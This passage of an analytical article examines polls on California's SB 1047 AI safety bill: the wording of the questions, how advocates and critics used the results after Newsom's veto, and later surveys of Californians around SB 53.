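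Both questions were still biased. The Chamber asked its version right after telling people that a state law would punish startups and drive away jobs. The collaborative version included an argument in each option, citing inaction by Congress in one and a confusing patchwork of state laws in the other. Binder asked only how important it was for California to develop AI safety rules, without mentioning the federal government, and 86% called it an important priority. Almost any reasonable goal would score well on a question that offers no alternative.

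### Opinions formed during the survey

Many respondents probably knew little or nothing about SB 1047 before the survey, a more basic problem that better wording could not have solved. None of the published results from these polls shows how many had heard of the bill. The closest figure is from the Chamber's poll, where 87% had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence, but a person could have heard a lot about ChatGPT without knowing that the Legislature was debating a safety bill.

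YouGov asked people for their view "based on what you've heard about this bill", but many voters outside California had probably heard of it only from the paragraph they had just read. Bold Decision more openly told respondents to answer given "everything you just read". In both cases, people with no prior opinion had to form one from what the pollster supplied, which is why the description could matter so much.

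For example, the two sponsors described the planned regulator differently. In July, the AI Policy Institute called it a division that would oversee compliance with AI safety requirements, and 53% supported it. The Chamber called it an agency that would determine how AI models could be developed, and listed it first among its reasons to dislike the bill. The comparison is rough, because the Chamber did not ask about the agency separately. But most people knew nothing about the regulator beyond what the polls told them, so they could not have corrected either description.

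A balanced question still gives a reasonable estimate of what voters would think after hearing a short version of both sides, and for SB 1047 that estimate was clearly favourable. It does not show what voters already think, or whether they will remember the bill at the next election. AIPI acknowledged part of this in its September release, saying that AI was less salient as a political issue than other topics.

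## How were the polls used, and did they change anything?

Supporters of SB 1047 used the polls to argue that Newsom had sided with the technology industry against his own voters. Opponents dismissed most of the polls as biased. The polls did not prevent the veto. California later passed laws that revived several of the bill's ideas, but there is no sign that the polls influenced them.

### What supporters made of the polls

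Colson called Newsom's veto "out of step with the people he's tasked with governing". The remark appears in Krietzberg's *AIPI director on what comes after SB 1047 veto*, a newsletter interview published on 5 November 2024, five weeks after the veto. Krietzberg supported it by citing AIPI's "repeated polling" on the bill and on AI legislation in general. Neither he nor Colson mentioned a poll about the veto itself, though the interview would have been an obvious place to do so if AIPI had run one by then.

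Colson also predicted that the bill's return in the next session was "beyond likely", because Californians considered the issue too important to drop.

Other supporters cited a higher figure. On the day of the veto, the bill's three co-sponsors issued a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which listed "77% of California voters" as part of a broad coalition for the bill, alongside unions, academics and the Legislature. The next day, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, repeated the figure in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), but as 77% of "Californians".

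The number came from the one-sided poll that Binder ran in May for one of the bill's co-sponsors. They could have cited the 62% from the September poll, whose wording Dean Ball helped write. That result was newer and much harder to dismiss.

According to the joint release, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 signed a petition. As a rough measure of how many people cared enough to act, these numbers are respectable for a technical bill but small compared with California's more than 22 million registered voters.

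Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said in the release that the veto exposed a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accused the governor of ignoring his constituents.

### Garrison Lovely's essay

Lovely made the fullest version of this argument in The Guardian on 16 October. He was hardly neutral by then. He describes nearly three months of full-time reporting on the bill in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, and his Jacobin article the day after the veto was headlined "With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy".

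In The Guardian, Lovely disputed an opponent's claim that "literally no one wants this" by citing six statewide polls that gave arguments for and against the bill. He wrote that they showed strong majorities in support, "which rose over time". He added that an average of two-thirds of each chamber had voted for it. The average is right, but it combines 75% of the Senate with 60% of the Assembly, and the Assembly's share was too small to override a veto.

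Lovely counted six polls, but only AIPI's four from 2024 are known to have given both sides' arguments. He must have included some that were less balanced than he said, or some with little public record.

Whether support for the bill rose depends on which polls are compared. AIPI found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August. The late August question, which The American Prospect printed in part, described the bill in nearly the same words as the July question. The 11-point increase between those two polls was probably real, since chance could explain only about seven points. But in September support was 62%, eight points lower than in late August.

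That drop is also too large to be explained by chance, but it does not show that the bill was losing popularity, because AIPI and Ball had rewritten the question. For the same reason, Binder's 77% in May cannot be used as a baseline to show that support fell over the summer. Lovely's claim therefore holds for AIPI's three summer polls, but not for the whole series. It also leaves out opposition, which rose too, so the bill's lead hardly changed.

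Lovely conceded that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all the surveys he had cited, and that opponents dismissed them as biased. He answered with the poll Ball had helped write. The university survey, which USC had published more than two weeks earlier, on 30 September, would have been a better answer. It gave the bill a slightly larger lead than the collaborative poll had. Christian Grose, a USC political scientist who worked on the survey, called the bill "quite popular among California voters".

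Grose and Lovely differed on why politicians had not followed public opinion. Grose said the bill divided elected Democrats because they had to balance the need for safety rules against fears of driving away innovation and jobs. Lovely blamed industry pressure. He pointed to a letter in which eight Democratic members of Congress asked for a veto, and calculated that the first three signatories had together received more than $4 million from the industry over their careers. The polls are good evidence that Newsom vetoed a bill most voters supported when asked, but they cannot settle this disagreement because they contain no information about his reasons.

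### The critics' objections

The most common objection was that the sponsors had got the answers they paid for. Lovely reported this objection without saying who had made it, and the AI Policy Institute also named no one when it explained why it had worked with Ball. ITIF, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, later made the argument at length about a different AI survey. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accused the polling firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to test Democratic messages, and called the result "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". But ITIF accepted that the public's underlying anxieties about AI were real.

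The objection applies to every poll on SB 1047 that included only one side's case, including the Chamber's, which Bold Decision used to argue for federal rather than state rules. At least some opponents were willing to use a sponsored poll when it supported their position.

Ball was well placed to say how much weight the polls deserved, but he is not known to have done so. Three weeks after the collaborative poll, he discussed the veto at length in Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, but did not bring up public opinion. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he treated hostility to AI as a real political force. He urged the bill's supporters not to ally with unions and campaigners against disinformation to push for a much broader law, though he wrote that this might be the path of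 least resistance given "public sentiment about AI". He seems to have worried more that politicians would act badly on public feeling than that the polls overstated it.

Some of Ball's comments on the podcast do bear on a second objection, that the public cannot judge technical provisions. He argued that the dispute over SB 1047 was largely about how fast AI's capabilities and risks would grow, and that the leading companies knew far more about this than he did. He also thought nobody knew what "reasonable care" would require in practice, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster. Ball didn't apply this to polling, but it fairly clearly implies that if a specialist can't tell what a clause would do, someone who has just read a paragraph about the bill can't either.

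Leicht makes a related argument about AI politics in general in *Seductive Salience*. He argues that public attention makes policy volatile, and advises people working on AI policy to keep measures that need "careful precision" out of the limelight where they can. AIPI's August questions on redactions and on whistleblower protection for contractors are examples of the kind of detail he has in mind.

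Supporters could reply that they never asked voters to settle the technical questions. The co-sponsors' release listed the 77% figure alongside more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and Lovely cited the endorsement of the two most-cited AI researchers alive. On this view, the public chooses the goal and experts vouch for the method. That is reasonable, but it means the polls can only show support for the goal. They were most convincing there, but the goal was also the least disputed point, since Newsom said he wanted safety rules too. The experts disagreed about the method.

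A third objection is that few people care. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that Americans answer questions about AI negatively but are a long way from acting on it. It cited a national survey by the pollster David Shor in which AI ranked 29th among the issues that mattered to people, and noted that Americans had disliked social media for ten years without much political result.

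AIPI admitted in 2024 that AI was not a leading issue. Colson told Krietzberg that attention to AI would increase "massively" as the technology became more capable, until it was people's top political issue. Shor's ranking suggests that this was still some way off in the spring of 2026. Colson also argued against waiting for the public to care, because companies with a stake in an established technology make it much harder to regulate.

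The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast of public opinion. But it is an argument for acting early, and would be just as strong without the polls. Low salience matters more for explaining Newsom's decision. A governor can veto a bill with a 37-point lead and lose little support if hardly anyone will remember the veto when they next vote.

### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Some supporters of SB 1047 distrusted the group from the start. Li had argued against the bill, and Lovely noted that she ran an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against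 it. Wiener was more diplomatic, saying in the co-sponsors' release that he looked forward to engaging with the group the following year.

The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) describes the report as stressing how much early policy choices matter, which was close to Colson's point about entrenched technology. The group also argued that more transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust, given how little outsiders knew about AI systems. Ball had called for much the same on the podcast the previous October.

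Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's recommendations closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. In his essay after the veto, Ball had suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and named transparency, whistleblower protection and audits as candidates. SB 53 covered the first two, and California added laws on independent AI audits in September 2026. Colson was right that the issue would return, but the new laws covered only parts of SB 1047 and left out its rules on shutdown and liability.

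Newsom, Wiener and the working group are not known to have credited polling for any of this. Newsom's office presented SB 53 as building on the experts' report. The law was also easier for companies to accept. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first violation that caused harm. Anthropic, which had said only that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, endorsed SB 53 outright. It is hard to say which of these factors mattered most, because the report pointed towards a narrower law, which in turn made industry support easier to win.

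The contents of SB 53 are further evidence that polling did not drive it, since lawmakers working from the polls would probably have chosen different provisions. The AI Policy Institute had found very wide support for an emergency shutdown capability and for liability for catastrophic harm. SB 53 requires no shutdown capability and creates no new liability for catastrophes. It does provide for CalCompute, one of the least popular elements in the institute's July poll.

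The polls may still have helped indirectly. A senator is more likely to try again with an idea that voters like, and a governor who has vetoed a popular bill has some reason to sign the next one. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has documented either.

### Later polls of Californians

Klaus and colleagues surveyed 1,601 adult Californians in English and Spanish through YouGov between 27 June and 24 July 2025, after the working group's report and before Newsom signed SB 53. The margin of error was 3.4 points. The survey came from the California branch of the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had co-led the working group, but the survey team had sole control of the questions.

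| Carnegie survey, summer 2025 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and give a detailed plan for preventing harm | 77% agree |
| The state should protect technology workers who report illegal uses of AI | 79% support |
| Organisations investing in AI should help set guidelines for its safe use | 72% agree |
| The state should create a public computing cluster for AI research | 45% support |

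The first result matches Binder's 77%, but it measures something else. Carnegie asked adults, including nonvoters, about a general principle and did not name a bill. The question included no argument against testing and left open whether the state or the federal government should act. The result is good evidence that Californians liked the idea of compulsory safety testing a year after the veto, but someone who agreed with that idea could still have preferred SB 53, SB 1047 or a federal law.

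Support for whistleblowers was similar in both parties, at 86% among Democrats and 84% among Republicans. The parties differed more on whether safety should come before innovation, with 60% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans strongly agreeing that it should.

Carnegie also asked which risks worried people most, a question the polls on SB 1047 had mostly skipped. Privacy came first, at 72%, followed by spam and fraud at 65%. Cyberattacks, one of the main harms SB 1047 targeted, worried 61%, and 56% named losing control of AI. Only 38% chose AI helping with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which supporters of SB 1047 had made central to their case. Klaus and colleagues were unsure whether people had considered this danger and judged it less worrying or were just less aware of it. Either way, many people who wanted AI regulation seem to have had more everyday harms in mind. They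 might have welcomed a law on particular uses of AI, the kind Newsom had said he preferred, at least as much as SB 1047.

Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, another 2025 survey, points in the same general direction. It found that 70% of 1,400 Californians wanted strong, enforceable AI laws. The firm ran the survey in April and May with TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and economic fairness. The result shows support for regulation in general, and few people would ask for weak, unenforceable laws.

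By 2026 the debate had shifted to whether California could keep its existing AI laws. In May, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, released a Public Policy Polling survey of voters in the Californian congressional district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was working on federal AI legislation. According to the group's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), most voters there opposed his efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic AI risks. The result is interesting because the district elects a Republican, and Republicans had been the least enthusiastic about SB 1047. But one district does not represent the whole state, and the sponsor had an obvious interest in the result. Like the 2025 surveys, this one did not ask about Newsom's veto.
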